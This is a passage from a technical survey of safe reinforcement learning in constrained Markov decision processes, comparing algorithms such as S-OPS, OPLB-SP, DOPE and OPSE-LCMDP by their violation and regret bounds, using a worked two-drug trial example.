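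The Lagrange multiplier can jump from one episode to the next, which abruptly changes the scores used to update the policy. Stradi and colleagues therefore use an existing policy optimiser whose guarantee holds for arbitrary sequences of scores. It works state by state and needs no linear program. Strong regret and strong violation both grow as Õ(√K), the same dependence on K as with linear programming. The algorithm needs ρ as an input, and its regret bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, but its violation bound does not depend on ρ.

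For problems with a single decision per episode, Pandit and colleagues also use a penalty weight that does not depend on past violations. They choose the lowest weight, up to a cap, at which the policy's estimated cost is within the budget. If the estimated cost jumps across the budget at that weight, the learner mixes the policies on either side of the jump. Both strong totals grow like √K when the error of the learner's regression model stays bounded. In simulations of selecting controllers for a quadrotor drone and for a building, the learner's strong violation was six to nine times lower than that of methods whose penalty weight depends on past violations, and its regret was lower or comparable.

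Strong violation bounds now extend to environments that change during learning. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) allows rewards and costs to vary arbitrarily between episodes, as long as they are linear in known features of states and actions. It proves Õ(√K) bounds on weak regret and strong violation without assuming that a strictly safe policy exists. However, the learner must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including the values for actions it did not take, which a doctor in a trial would not know.

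### A violation total that almost stops growing

An Õ(√K) bound still lets the strong violation grow without limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) reduces the bound to Õ(1), which is constant apart from logarithmic factors. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularisation with a safety margin ε_k that shrinks roughly like k^(−1/6), and aims for a cost of b − ε_k in episode k.

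Liu and colleagues had already used a shrinking margin in their OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm, but to control a weak total, for which it is enough that the sum of the margins exceeds the sum of the errors. Controlling a strong total requires each margin to exceed the error in its own episode, because an overly cautious episode cannot make up for an unsafe one. In FlexDOME, the effect of the starting policy shrinks like k^(−1/2), the optimisation error like k^(−1/3), and both the error from limited data and the bias from regularisation like k^(−1/6). The margin therefore cannot shrink faster than k^(−1/6). After some number of episodes the margin covers all of these errors together and, by the proof, no further violations occur.

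Aiming below the budget lowers the learner's expected reward. In the trial, a margin of ε lowers it by 1.4ε per episode. The sum of k^(−1/6) over K episodes grows like K^(5/6), and so does FlexDOME's bound on strong regret. Quadrupling the number of episodes multiplies that bound by about 3.2, compared with 2 for a √K bound.

The constant can also be enormous. The proof assumes that every episode in an initial phase may violate the constraint by as much as H. This phase lasts until the margin has shrunk to half the Slater margin. For the two-drug trial with δ = 0.05, the formulas of Zuo and colleagues give a starting margin of about 154, compared with a budget of only 0.35, and an initial phase of roughly 10²⁰ episodes. The violation bound is therefore too large to be useful for a trial of any realistic length. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ in their experiments on random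 20-state problems to make it less conservative. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero while the other methods oscillated, but the theorem does not cover margins that small.

Even a modest constant bound would allow unsafe episodes. If the strong violation in the trial is at most 10, the learner can still give F to every patient for 40 episodes, since each such episode adds 0.25. The bound would be the same for a run of 1,000 episodes or a million, but the first 40 episodes could still all be unsafe.

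FlexDOME's first two episodes show how such violations arise. Its first policy chooses all actions with equal probability, because it has no safe policy to start from. In the trial, this policy happens to cost exactly 0.35. The price starts at zero, so the first update depends only on reward. Even if FlexDOME knew every reward and cost exactly, its second policy would give F to about 67% of patients, at a cost of 0.43. The margin affects the price only after that update, too late to keep the second episode within the budget.

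Müller and colleagues noted in 2024 that exploring an unknown CMDP without violations requires further assumptions. Guarantees of zero violation rely on a known safe policy, which FlexDOME does not require.

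## How pessimistic cost estimates keep every episode safe

A learner that starts with one known safe policy can try others and still keep every episode within the budget. The proof has three premises:

1. With probability at least 1−δ, the confidence event occurs, so the true environment lies in the confidence set in every episode.
2. When the confidence event occurs, the pessimistic cost of every policy is at least its true expected cost.
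3. In every episode, the learner plays either the baseline or a policy whose pessimistic cost is at most b.

Therefore, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy that the learner plays is safe.

Premise 2 holds because a policy's pessimistic cost is at least its cost in the worst model in the confidence set, and the true environment is one of those models. Premise 3 describes the algorithm, so a designer can check it by reading the code. Only premise 1 involves chance, and it can fail if the environment changes during the run. Premise 1 covers all episodes at once, so the conclusion does too.

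The safety argument does not depend on rewards or on how the learner finds a candidate policy. A poor search method may waste time on bad candidates, but it cannot make an episode unsafe as long as the learner checks each candidate's pessimistic cost before playing it.

Premise 2 has to hold for every policy because the learner chooses its policy after seeing the data. Suppose the learner had a separate interval for each of 100 policies, each with a 5% chance of lying too low. It would then underestimate the cost of about five policies, and a search for policies that fit the budget would tend to pick from those five. There are also infinitely many policies, so separate intervals could never cover them all. The algorithms instead build intervals for a finite list of unknown numbers: the expected cost of each action in each state, and the probability of each transition. These numbers determine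 the cost of every policy, so if all the intervals are correct, no policy's pessimistic cost is below its true cost.

### Where the union bound enters

Premise 1 follows from a union bound over many small failure probabilities. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) find that m constraints involve at most m|S|²|A|/2 unknown numbers, counting the same state at two different steps as two states. For each unknown number, they use a separate interval for every possible number of observations from 1 to K, and they make each interval wide enough to fail with probability at most δ/(4m|S|²|A|K). Multiplying this by the number of intervals gives a total failure probability of at most δ/8, which leaves the rest of δ for the regret proof.

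Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of observations, but the number of patients who receive drug F depends on earlier results. If good early results lead the learner to use F more, the sample size and the sample average are no longer independent. The separate intervals for each amount of data deal with this by covering every sample size that could occur.

In the drug trial, suppose K = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and only the cost of F is unknown. After 500 trials of F, a single interval would extend 0.06 on either side of the average. For all 2,000 intervals to hold at once, that interval would have to extend about 0.11 on either side.

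### Mixing an untested policy with the baseline

The learner now needs a way to satisfy premise 3 without playing the baseline for ever. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a simple one in their algorithm S-OPS. In each episode the learner picks a candidate policy and computes an upper bound w on its cost. If w is within the budget, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin and plays the baseline with probability

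λ = (w − b)/(w − c₀),

where c₀ is the baseline's cost, and the candidate with probability 1 − λ. When w is correct, the true cost of this mixture is at most

λc₀ + (1 − λ)w = w − λ(w − c₀) = w − (w − b) = b.

In the trial, the candidate is F, the budget is 0.35 and c₀ = 0.1. Before the first patient, the learner has no data on F. The cost of one decision cannot exceed 1, so the learner sets w = 1. The rule gives the baseline a probability of 0.65/0.9, or 72.2%, which leaves 27.8% for F. This first policy is safe whatever F's true cost is. As data accumulate, w falls and the share of F rises. The table assumes that the measured average is always 0.6 and rounds w after 500 trials to 0.1.

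| Trials of F so far | Upper bound w | Probability of F | True cost of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 27.8% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 33.8% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 41.7% | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 50.0% | 0.35 |

Progress is slow both early and late. The interval is so wide at first that w stays at 1 until about 36 patients have received F. Later, raising the share from 41.7% to 49% requires reducing the width from 0.1 to 0.01, which takes about 100 times as much data.

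The learner tries F before it knows whether F is safe on its own, and F is in fact unsafe, with a cost of 0.6. A learner that waited for proof that F fits the budget would never try it, so it would never find the best safe policy, which gives F to half the patients. With the mixing rule, the learner can observe F from the first episode because the safety guarantee applies to the mixture. Zuo and Stradi point out that the probability of playing the candidate never falls below d/H, so the learner keeps getting new data.

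Once the coin lands on F, the patient's chance of a reaction rises from 24% to 60%. The policy still counts as safe because safety is defined by the risk before the toss. In longer problems, S-OPS tosses the coin once, at the start of the episode, and follows the selected policy until the end, even if that policy is unsafe on its own.

Zuo and Stradi show that the rule needs only an upper bound on the baseline's cost. If the doctors knew only that B causes reactions in at most 20% of patients, they would use c₀ = 0.2, and the first policy would give F to 18.8% of patients instead of 27.8%. With several constraints, the learner computes λ for each one that the candidate might break and uses the largest.

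S-OPS is optimistic about cost when it chooses its candidate and pessimistic only when it sets the coin's odds. Other algorithms are pessimistic from the start and consider only policies whose upper bound on cost is within the budget. In the trial, both designs give F the same share. After 500 trials, the lower end of the interval for F is 0.5, so an optimistic learner could propose a candidate that plays F 62.5% of the time. The upper bound on this candidate's cost is 0.475, so the coin selects the baseline one time in three, which reduces F's share to 41.7%. A learner that directly chooses the largest share of F with a pessimistic cost of at most 0.35 also plays F 41.7% of the time.

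### OPLB-SP: deciding when to play the baseline

At the start of learning, the intervals may be so wide that no policy passes the pessimistic check. Kitamura and colleagues solve this problem for linear bandits with an algorithm called OPLB-SP (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit with Safe Policy). In a linear bandit, each episode has one decision, and each action is a list of D numbers, called features. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these features, with weights unknown to the learner. One observation can therefore give information about many similar actions.

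The learner starts with the baseline, its margin d, the number of episodes K and two constants, C and C_r. In episode k it does the following, if the constraint is written as a limit on cost:

1. Estimate the reward and cost weights by regularised least squares from all earlier episodes. Call the resulting estimates for a policy r̂(π) and ĉ(π), and compute its uncertainty β(π).
2. If Cβ(baseline) > d/2, play the baseline.
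3. Otherwise, consider all policies with ĉ(π) + Cβ(π) ≤ b, and play the one with the highest r̂(π) + C_rβ(π).
4. Draw an action from the policy, and record its reward and cost.

The uncertainty β(π) is the average of √(aᵀΛ⁻¹a) over the actions that π may draw, where a is the action's feature vector and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of aaᵀ over all earlier actions. The square root is large for actions unlike those in the data. If each drug in the trial has its own feature, β for a drug with n earlier patients is 1/√(1+n). The constant C converts β(π) into a confidence width and grows with √(D log(K/δ)). The regret proof requires a reward constant C_r that is larger than C by a factor of about 1 + 2/d.

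With probability at least 1−δ, the true cost c(π) of every policy in every episode satisfies

c(π) ≤ ĉ(π) + Cβ(π) ≤ c(π) + 2Cβ(π).

The first inequality makes line 3 safe, because any policy that passes the check has a true cost of at most b. Line 2 is safe because the baseline is safe. Every episode uses one of these two lines, so OPLB-SP has zero violation.

The second inequality explains the threshold d/2. When the learner reaches line 3, Cβ(baseline) is at most d/2, so the baseline's pessimistic cost is at most c(baseline) + d. By the definition of the margin, this is at most b. The baseline therefore passes the check, so line 3 always has at least one policy to choose from.

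The learner also has to stop using line 2 reasonably soon, or it would be no better than one that always plays B. Each time it plays the baseline, it collects data on exactly the actions whose uncertainty triggered the rule, so that uncertainty falls. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard result, limits the sum of the squared uncertainties of all the actions drawn in a run to 2D log(1 + K/D). Each episode that uses line 2 adds at least d²/(4C²) to this sum, apart from random variation that the proof handles separately. Dividing the limit by this minimum gives a bound on the number of baseline episodes proportional to DC² log(K/δ)/d². Because C² also contains a logarithm of K, the bound grows like log² K, which is still far slower than K.

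In the trial, with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, C is about 3.6. The learner plays the baseline until 3.6/√(1+n) is at most 0.125, which takes 832 patients. With a million patients in the trial, it takes 1,032. The general bound of Kitamura and colleagues is much looser, at about 172,000 episodes for the 10,000-patient trial, which is more than the whole run. The bound is useful because it grows slowly with K, but it isn't a good guide to how long the phase lasts in practice.

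The uncertainty about a fixed policy never rises as data come in, so OPLB-SP runs all its baseline episodes at the beginning. When they end, the learner has no data on F. Its pessimistic cost estimate for F is then 3.6, since the algorithm does not cap the estimate at 1, and the first exploring policy gives F to only about 3.7% of patients. The mixing rule would have started at 27.8% with the first patient and given F to at least 230 of the first 832 on average. Both learners are given that B's cost is at most b − d. The mixing rule uses this bound directly, whereas OPLB-SP measures the baseline's cost from scratch.

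Kitamura and colleagues based their rule on the baseline's uncertainty because such a rule carries over to problems with many steps. Earlier algorithms for linear bandits avoided the opening phase by treating the safe action as a known point in the feature space. In a problem with many steps, the constraint applies to a whole policy, which may not correspond to any single point.

### Many steps and unknown transitions

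When an episode has more than one step, the learner can be wrong about where an action leads as well as what it costs. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance of relapse after some treatment, but the true chance is 15%. If a relapse can add up to H to the cost of the remaining steps, the learner may underestimate the expected cost by up to 0.05H. An error in a transition probability can therefore change the expected cost by up to H times as much as an error of the same size in an immediate cost.

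The algorithm DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), by Bura and colleagues, builds this factor into its pessimistic cost for taking action a in state s:

c̄(s,a) = ĉ(s,a) + u_c(s,a) + H · u_P(s,a).

The first term is the average cost observed so far, and u_c is the width of its confidence interval. The last term is H times the total width of the confidence intervals for the probabilities of all possible next states. Both widths shrink roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has taken the action in that state at that step.

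In each episode, DOPE jointly chooses a policy π_k and a transition model P_k from the confidence set. It picks the pair with the highest optimistic reward, subject to the pessimistic cost of running π_k in P_k being at most b. This leaves a gap in the safety argument, because DOPE may choose a model in which costly states are rarer than they really are. A policy that stays within the budget in P_k might then exceed it in the true environment P.

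The extra terms in the pessimistic cost close the gap. Let V_c(π; P) be the expected cost of π in model P. Let U_c and U_P be the expected totals of u_c and H · u_P over an episode in which π_k runs in P_k. On the confidence event,

V_c(π_k; P) ≤ V_c(π_k; P_k) + U_P
≤ V_ĉ(π_k; P_k) + U_c + U_P
= V_c̄(π_k; P_k)
≤ b.

The first line replaces the true transitions with those of P_k and adds U_P to account for the change. The second replaces the true costs with the observed averages and adds U_c for the same reason. The third line holds by the definition of c̄, and the fourth is the constraint that DOPE imposed when it chose the policy. Every quantity after the first is an expectation under P_k, a model the learner has, so the learner can compute the final bound without knowing the true environment.

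The first line needs a more careful proof than Bura and colleagues give. They assume that the next-state probabilities in P and P_k differ by at most u_P in total. The total can reach 2u_P, because each model can differ from the estimate by u_P in opposite directions. The inequality still holds because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Any probability added to some next states must be taken from others, so a total difference of 2u_P moves a probability of only u_P. Each unit of probability moved can raise the later cost by at most H, which gives H · u_P as required.

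DOPE's confidence event combines three events: the transition intervals are correct, the cost and reward intervals are correct, and the learner visits each state about as often as expected under its policies. These fail with probability at most 2δ, 2δ and δ, so by the union bound all three hold with probability at least 1−5δ. Setting δ = 0.01 makes this 95%. The chain of inequalities uses only the first two events, and the third is needed to show that the learner can eventually leave the baseline.

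### The opening phase

DOPE plays only the baseline for its first K₀ episodes, because until then its optimisation problem may have no solution. The penalties are very large when data are scarce. For example, suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, with δ = 0.01, and one action leads to either of two states with equal probability. After 1,000 observations of this action, DOPE's formula gives a transition penalty of about 14.5 for a single step, even though the entire episode can cost at most 10.

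The baseline certainly passes the check once 2U_c + U_P, now computed for the baseline in the true environment, is at most d. Bura and colleagues bound the waiting time with an argument much like the one for OPLB-SP. Suppose that the condition has failed in each of the first n episodes, all of which the learner spent on the baseline. The total uncertainty over those episodes then exceeds nd. But uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so the total can be at most about |S|H²√(|A|n). The first quantity grows in proportion to n and the second only with its square root, so n cannot exceed roughly

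K₀ = |S|²|A|H⁴/d²,

up to constants and logarithms. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this by 16, if the margin stays the same. In the 10-state example, with a margin of 2.5 and similar uncertainty at every step, each action that the baseline uses would need about 290,000 observations.

Bura and colleagues show that, after the opening phase, some policy passes the check and has a positive chance of visiting every state and action that the best safe policy uses. This rules out the possibility that only the baseline passes, which would leave the learner stuck.

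Liu and colleagues handle the switch differently in OptPess-LP. Their learner evaluates policies in a single model estimated from the data and adds a penalty of (1 + H|S|) confidence widths to each step's cost. It plays the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below (b + c₀)/2, the midpoint between the baseline's known cost and the budget, which is 0.225 in the trial. The length of this phase therefore depends on the data, and half of the margin between the baseline's known cost and the budget remains for exploration when it ends.

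S-OPS stays safe without an opening phase, even though it also works with many steps and unknown transitions. It caps its upper bound on cost at H, the highest possible cost, and takes the baseline's cost as given, so it can mix in a candidate policy from the first episode. For a 10-step problem with a budget of 3.5 and a baseline cost of 1, it starts by trying the candidate with probability 2.5/9, or 27.8%, the same as in the trial.

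Bura and colleagues tested DOPE in simulation, where they could compute each policy's true cost. In one task, a wireless base station streams media to a device and may use its fast service in at most 5 of the 10 steps on average. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded this limit, while OptCMDP, which is optimistic about cost, accumulated large violations. The result agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of the probability in its guarantee, because the researchers averaged over only 20 runs. Even if each run had a 5% chance of a violation, there would be a 36% chance of no violations in 20 runs.

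### Problems with too many states to list

DOPE and OptPess-LP solve a linear program whose size grows with the number of states, so they can't be used for very large problems. Kitamura and colleagues extend the idea behind OPLB-SP to such problems with an algorithm called OPSE-LCMDP, which assumes that the transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features of states and actions.

Like the Lagrangian methods, OPSE-LCMDP puts a weight on cost, but it searches for a new weight in every episode and checks that the resulting policy's pessimistic cost is at most the budget b before playing it. It first tries the largest weight allowed. If that policy fails the check, the learner plays the baseline. If it passes, the learner tries a weight of zero and plays that policy if it also passes. Otherwise, the learner repeatedly halves the range of weights, keeping the upper end at a weight whose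 policy has passed, and finally plays the policy at the upper end.

The search relies on higher penalties on cost leading to safer policies. Kitamura and colleagues prove this for exact costs, but it can fail for estimated ones. The learner could then settle on a needlessly high penalty, but the episode would still be safe because the learner plays only a policy that has passed the check. In some episodes, the baseline's uncertainty is too high to guarantee that the search will succeed, but the number of these episodes again grows only logarithmically with K.

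In simulations, OPSE-LCMDP had no violations, while an earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem did. The method handles only one constraint, since several would require searching over several penalty weights at once. It also assumes that every episode starts in the same state, because the learner's certainty about the baseline depends on the starting state.

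## How the cumulative regret bound is proved

The safety proof also holds for a learner that always plays the baseline, so the regret bound needs a separate proof. The learner must find better policies quickly while playing only policies that pass the pessimistic check. The proof starts from the standard one for problems without a budget and fixes the one step that fails when there is a budget.

### The proof without a budget

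Suppose that each episode has one decision and that nothing limits the cost. In episode k, the learner gives every policy π an optimistic score s_k(π), which is its estimated reward plus a confidence radius w_k(π). On the confidence event, the estimate is within w_k(π) of the true expected reward r(π), so

r(π) ≤ s_k(π) ≤ r(π) + 2w_k(π).

The learner plays the policy π_k with the highest score. If π⋆ is the best policy, then

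r(π⋆) ≤ s_k(π⋆) ≤ s_k(π_k) ≤ r(π_k) + 2w_k(π_k).

The outer inequalities hold on the confidence event, and the middle one holds because the learner chose the policy with the highest score. The regret in episode k is therefore at most 2w_k(π_k), the full width of the confidence interval for the policy played. An episode can have large regret only if this interval is wide, and in that case the episode supplies some of the data needed to narrow it.

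After n observations of an action, the radius is c/√n, where c depends only weakly on K and δ. With a single action, the radii over K episodes add up to less than 2c√K, as in the proof for OptCMDP. With several actions, the total is largest when the learner uses them all equally often. The regret is therefore at most 4c√(|A|K), apart from a small amount for the first use of each action.

### The step that a budget breaks

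The middle inequality, s_k(π⋆) ≤ s_k(π_k), is guaranteed only if the learner could have chosen π⋆. With a budget, the learner may choose only policies whose pessimistic cost is at most b, and the best safe policy may not be one of them. Bura and colleagues say the usual analysis fails here. In the drug trial, π⋆ gives F to half the patients and uses the entire budget. Any overestimate of F's cost raises the pessimistic cost of π⋆ above 0.35, so the learner cannot choose π⋆ however long the trial lasts.

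In this example we can calculate the loss exactly. Let ε be the amount by which the upper bound on F's cost exceeds the true cost of 0.6, and suppose that the learner knows B's cost. The largest share of F that passes the check is p = 0.25/(0.5 + ε). The policy's expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7p, compared with 0.55 for π⋆, so the loss per episode is

0.7(0.5 − p) = 0.35ε/(0.5 + ε).

| ε | Upper bound on F's cost | Share of F | Loss per episode |
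|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 27.8% | 0.156 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 41.7% | 0.058 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 45.5% | 0.032 |

The loss is also 1.4pε, because the policy leaves pε of the budget unused and each unit of budget is worth 1.4 units of reward in this trial. Since ε shrinks like 1/√n as data on F accumulate, the losses add up in the same way as the confidence widths did.

Suppose the measured average for F stays at 0.6 and the intervals are wide enough to hold jointly with δ = 0.05. Over 2,000 patients, the learner loses about 164, whereas always playing B would lose 700. Over 8,000 patients, the learner loses about 391, and always playing B would lose 2,800.

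### Why the learner needs a larger reward bonus

The two-drug trial is an easy case because the learner always gains by using as much F as the check allows. Adding a third drug can stop it from learning about F at all. Suppose drug G has a known reward of 0.45 and a known cost of 0.35. Before any data on F arrive, F's pessimistic cost is 1, so a mixture of B and F can contain at most 27.8% F. Even if the learner assumes F has the highest possible reward, 1, this mixture scores only 0.42. The learner therefore plays G, gains no data about F, and faces the same choice in the next episode. It loses 0.1 in every episode because the best safe policy is still the half-and-half mixture of B and F.

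Ordinary optimism fails here because the learner lacks information about F's cost, while the bonus reflects only uncertainty about F's reward. The solution is to score F above any reward it could have. If the learner scores F at 1.46, the mixture with 27.8% F scores 0.55, which matches the true reward of π⋆ and beats G. The added 1.46 − 0.9 = 0.56 is 1.4 times the cost uncertainty ε = 0.4.

The factor of 1.4 depends on the baseline. Replacing π⋆ with B gives up 0.35 of reward and frees 0.25 of budget, and 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. In general, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner may have to give up as much as 1/d units of reward for each unit of budget it needs, so the bonus in the proof contains 1/d. The larger bonus cannot make an episode unsafe, because the cost check does not use it.

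### The repair in OPLB-SP

Kitamura and colleagues use this idea in their proof for OPLB-SP, the linear-bandit algorithm that plays the baseline until it is certain enough of the baseline's cost. As before, β(π) measures the uncertainty about a policy, and multiplying it by C gives a confidence radius. When the confidence event holds, the reward estimate r̂(π) is within Cβ(π) of the true reward r(π), and the pessimistic cost is at most c(π) + 2Cβ(π).

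Consider a mixture π_α that plays π⋆ with probability α and the baseline otherwise. Its true cost is at most b − (1−α)d, because π⋆ costs at most b and the baseline costs at most b − d. The mixture is certain to pass the check if this slack covers its uncertainty:

2Cβ(π_α) ≤ (1−α)d.

At α = 0 the mixture is the baseline, and the condition holds after the opening phase because that phase ends when Cβ(baseline) is at most d/2. As α rises to 1, the slack falls steadily to zero. If π⋆ is still uncertain, the two sides are equal at some value of α, and the proof uses that value.

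In the trial with ε = 0.4, the pessimistic cost of π⋆ is 0.2 above its true cost. The mixture's pessimistic cost is therefore 0.2α above its true cost, which equals the slack of 0.25(1−α) when α is 5/9. Since π⋆ gives F to half the patients, this mixture gives it to 27.8%, the same share as in the table.

The mixture earns less than π⋆, but by at most 1−α, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. By the choice of α, 1−α equals 2Cβ(π_α)/d, so

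r(π⋆) ≤ r(π_α) + (2C/d)β(π_α).

The reward that the mixture loses is thus at most a multiple of its own uncertainty, and a bonus of that size makes up for it. OPLB-SP scores policies by s_k(π) = r̂(π) + C_rβ(π), where C_r = C(1 + 2/d). One part of the bonus, Cβ(π), covers the error in the reward estimate. The other part, (2C/d)β(π), covers the loss from mixing in the baseline. Therefore

r(π⋆) ≤ r(π_α) + (2C/d)β(π_α)
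≤ r̂(π_α) + C_rβ(π_α)
= s_k(π_α)
≤ s_k(π_k).

The last line holds because the mixture passed the check, so the learner could have chosen it and chose a policy with at least as high a score. The chosen policy's score is therefore at least the true reward of π⋆, a guarantee that the budget had removed.

The mixture exists only in the proof. The learner does not know π⋆ and never computes π_α, whereas S-OPS really plays its mixture.

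### From one episode to the whole run

The regret now splits into three parts. Let N₀ be the number of episodes that the learner spends on the baseline in the opening phase. With both sums running over the remaining episodes,

Reg(K) ≤ N₀ + Σ [r(π⋆) − s_k(π_k)] + Σ [s_k(π_k) − r(π_k)].

The N₀ baseline episodes add at most N₀ to the cumulative regret, because each loses at most 1. By the earlier bound on the opening phase, N₀ is at most of order DC²/d², up to logarithmic factors, where D is the number of features.

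The sum of r(π⋆) − s_k(π_k) is at most zero, by the mixture argument.

The remaining sum is the total amount by which the scores overstate the rewards of the policies played. Each term is at most (C + C_r)β(π_k), because the estimate exceeds the true reward by at most Cβ(π_k) and the bonus adds C_rβ(π_k). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the β(π_k) is at most √K times the square root of the sum of their squares. The elliptical potential lemma bounds that sum of squares by a term of order D log K. The remaining sum is therefore of order C_r√(DK), up to logarithmic factors.

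Since C grows like √D and C_r like √D/d, the result is

Reg(K) = Õ(D²/d² + D√K/d).

Kitamura and colleagues state the √K term as √(D³K)/d, which is √D times what their own expression C_r√(DK) gives. Safety and the regret bound both hold with probability at least 1−2δ. One δ covers the chance that the confidence event fails, and the other covers the chance that the actions drawn are unrepresentative of the policies they came from.

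The constants make the bound very loose for the trial. With d = 0.25, C_r is nine times C. With δ = 0.05 and all constants included, the full bound stays above the regret of always playing B until about three million patients have taken part. For a shorter trial, the theorem does not rule out OPLB-SP doing worse than a learner that never explores.

### Bounds for problems with many steps

The same three parts appear in problems with many steps. Liu and colleagues mix two policies by tossing a coin once, at the start of the episode, and then show that some ordinary policy without the initial coin toss earns the same expected reward. Bura and colleagues get the same result by averaging how often the two policies visit each state and action. Total reward can now be as high as H, so the mixture can lose up to H(1−α), and the bonus grows from order 1/d to order H/d.

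The table compares the leading terms of five bounds. S, A and D are the numbers of states, actions and features. The last column gives the factor multiplying √K, ignoring constants and logarithms, for the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 2.5. The OPSE-LCMDP entry uses one feature for each state-action pair, so D = 20.

| Algorithm | What it assumes | Leading term | Factor in the example |
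|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | Known transitions, one run of T steps | T^(3/4) | Not comparable |
| OptPess-LP | Short list of states | (H³/d) · S^1.5 · √(AK) | 17,900 |
| DOPE | Short list of states | (H³/d) · S · √(AK) | 5,700 |
| DOPE+ | Short list of states | (H^2.5/d) · S · √(AK) | 1,800 |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Linear in D known features | (H⁴/d) · D^2.5 · √K | 7.2 million |

C-UCRL, by Zheng and Ratliff, has the slowest rate even though it is given the transition probabilities. It measures regret over one continuing run and compares average rewards per step. In its k-th round, it runs the baseline for h steps and then an optimised policy for (k−1)h steps, so only about √(2hT) of the first T steps use the baseline.

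Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm uses the ordinary reward bonus and caps its estimates at 1, so the optimised policy can avoid an uncertain action, as it avoided F when G was available. Only the baseline's steps are certain to supply data about such an action. They provide about √T observations, which leaves an error of order T^(−1/4). Over T steps, errors of that size add up to order T^(3/4), the rate that Zheng and Ratliff prove. Quadrupling the length of the run multiplies this bound by about 2.8, compared with 2 for a √T bound.

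OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, uses the enlarged bonus to reach the √K rate with unknown transitions. Its reward bonus is 1 + 4H/d times the ordinary one, or 17 times in the 10-state example. This is large enough to make the learner favour uncertain actions whenever the cost check allows them, so after the opening phase it no longer depends on the baseline for data.

DOPE improves on this by a factor of √S. In the proof, the saving comes from narrower confidence intervals for the transitions, although Bura and colleagues credit DOPE's "double optimism" about both rewards and transitions. OptPess-LP gives every possible next state the same confidence radius, so for an action with 100 possible next states, the radii add up to 100 times that radius. DOPE uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives unlikely outcomes shorter intervals. If the 100 next states are equally likely, the total is only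 about 10 times the OptPess-LP radius, apart from constants and a term that shrinks faster.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the power of H in the regret bound with an algorithm called DOPE+. DOPE multiplies the transition error at every step by H, the worst case. But an episode's total cost lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². By the law of total variance, the variances contributed by the separate transitions also add up to at most H². Their standard deviations over the H steps therefore add up to at most H^1.5, whereas assuming the worst case at every step would give H². With 10 steps, the sum is at most about 32 instead of 100.

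Yu and colleagues also found a small flaw in DOPE's opening phase. The proof assumes that the penalty for uncertainty never increases as data come in, but the estimated variance in Bernstein's inequality can increase after a surprising observation. They replaced the penalty with a slightly larger expression that cannot increase, which leaves the order of DOPE's bound unchanged.

Even without a budget, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order H^1.5 · √(SAK) on every problem. This limit also applies to safe learning, which includes problems whose costs never matter. If the baseline margin is a fixed fraction of H, the DOPE+ bound becomes H^1.5 · S√(AK). This matches the limit in the episode length H and the number of episodes K, and exceeds it only by a factor of √S.

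The regret bound for OPSE-LCMDP doesn't depend on the number of states, because the learner only has to learn weights for D features. Kitamura and colleagues use softmax policies when the algorithm searches for a penalty on cost. These policies choose higher-scoring actions more often, and their action probabilities change smoothly with the scores. This smoothness lets a single confidence event cover every policy the search might produce.

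A small change in the penalty can alter the estimated cost by a factor of up to (KH)^H, but the search halves its range at each iteration, so it needs only about H log₂(KH) iterations. With H = 10 steps per episode and K = 1 million episodes, that is about 230 iterations.

With few states, the bound is far worse than DOPE's (see the last column of the table). With 20 features, 2 actions and 10 steps, it is smaller than DOPE's only above about 12,600 states. The theorem also separates out the regret due to safety. Without a budget, the regret bound would be H²√(D³K). Making up for pessimism adds a term DH²/d times as large, which is 800 times in the 10-state example.

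The table leaves out terms that do not grow with K, and these can be very large. DOPE's proof includes one of order S⁴H⁹A/d². In the 10-state example, the √K term exceeds it only after about 3 × 10¹⁷ episodes. These figures come from the proof, and simulations are a better guide to the algorithm's likely behaviour.

### DOPE in simulation

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and OptCMDP in three small environments, averaging the results over 20 runs. The first was a loop of three states in which staying in place uses up the budget. The second was the media-streaming task from the previous section, with 21 possible buffer levels. In the third, a shop with room for six items tried to maximise its weekly revenue while limiting its purchase and storage costs. The researchers obtained each baseline policy by solving the problem with a fraction of the real budget, given as 20% in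 the main text and 10% or 20% in the appendix.

OptCMDP had the lowest regret in the streaming and inventory tasks, but it violated the constraint in all three environments. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it played the baseline, then bent towards √K growth. OptPess-LP took a long time to reach √K growth in the three-state loop and had not reached it in the other two environments by the end of the experiment. AlwaysSafe, which applies only to the loop, did not reach √K growth there.

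The regret bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE have the same order in K, and their leading terms differ only by a factor of √S, which is 1.7 for the loop and 4.6 for the streaming task. We would hardly expect factors this small to make one algorithm learn while the other stays on the baseline. Much of this difference in behavior comes from the algorithms' rules for leaving the baseline.

In the streaming task, OptPess-LP adds 1 + HS = 211 confidence radii to the cost of each of the 10 steps. If the baseline costs 1 and the budget is 5, these penalties must total less than 2 before the learner may try any other policy. By the algorithm's formula, this takes more than 30 million episodes, even if the baseline passes through the same states every time. DOPE's formula gives an opening phase of about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

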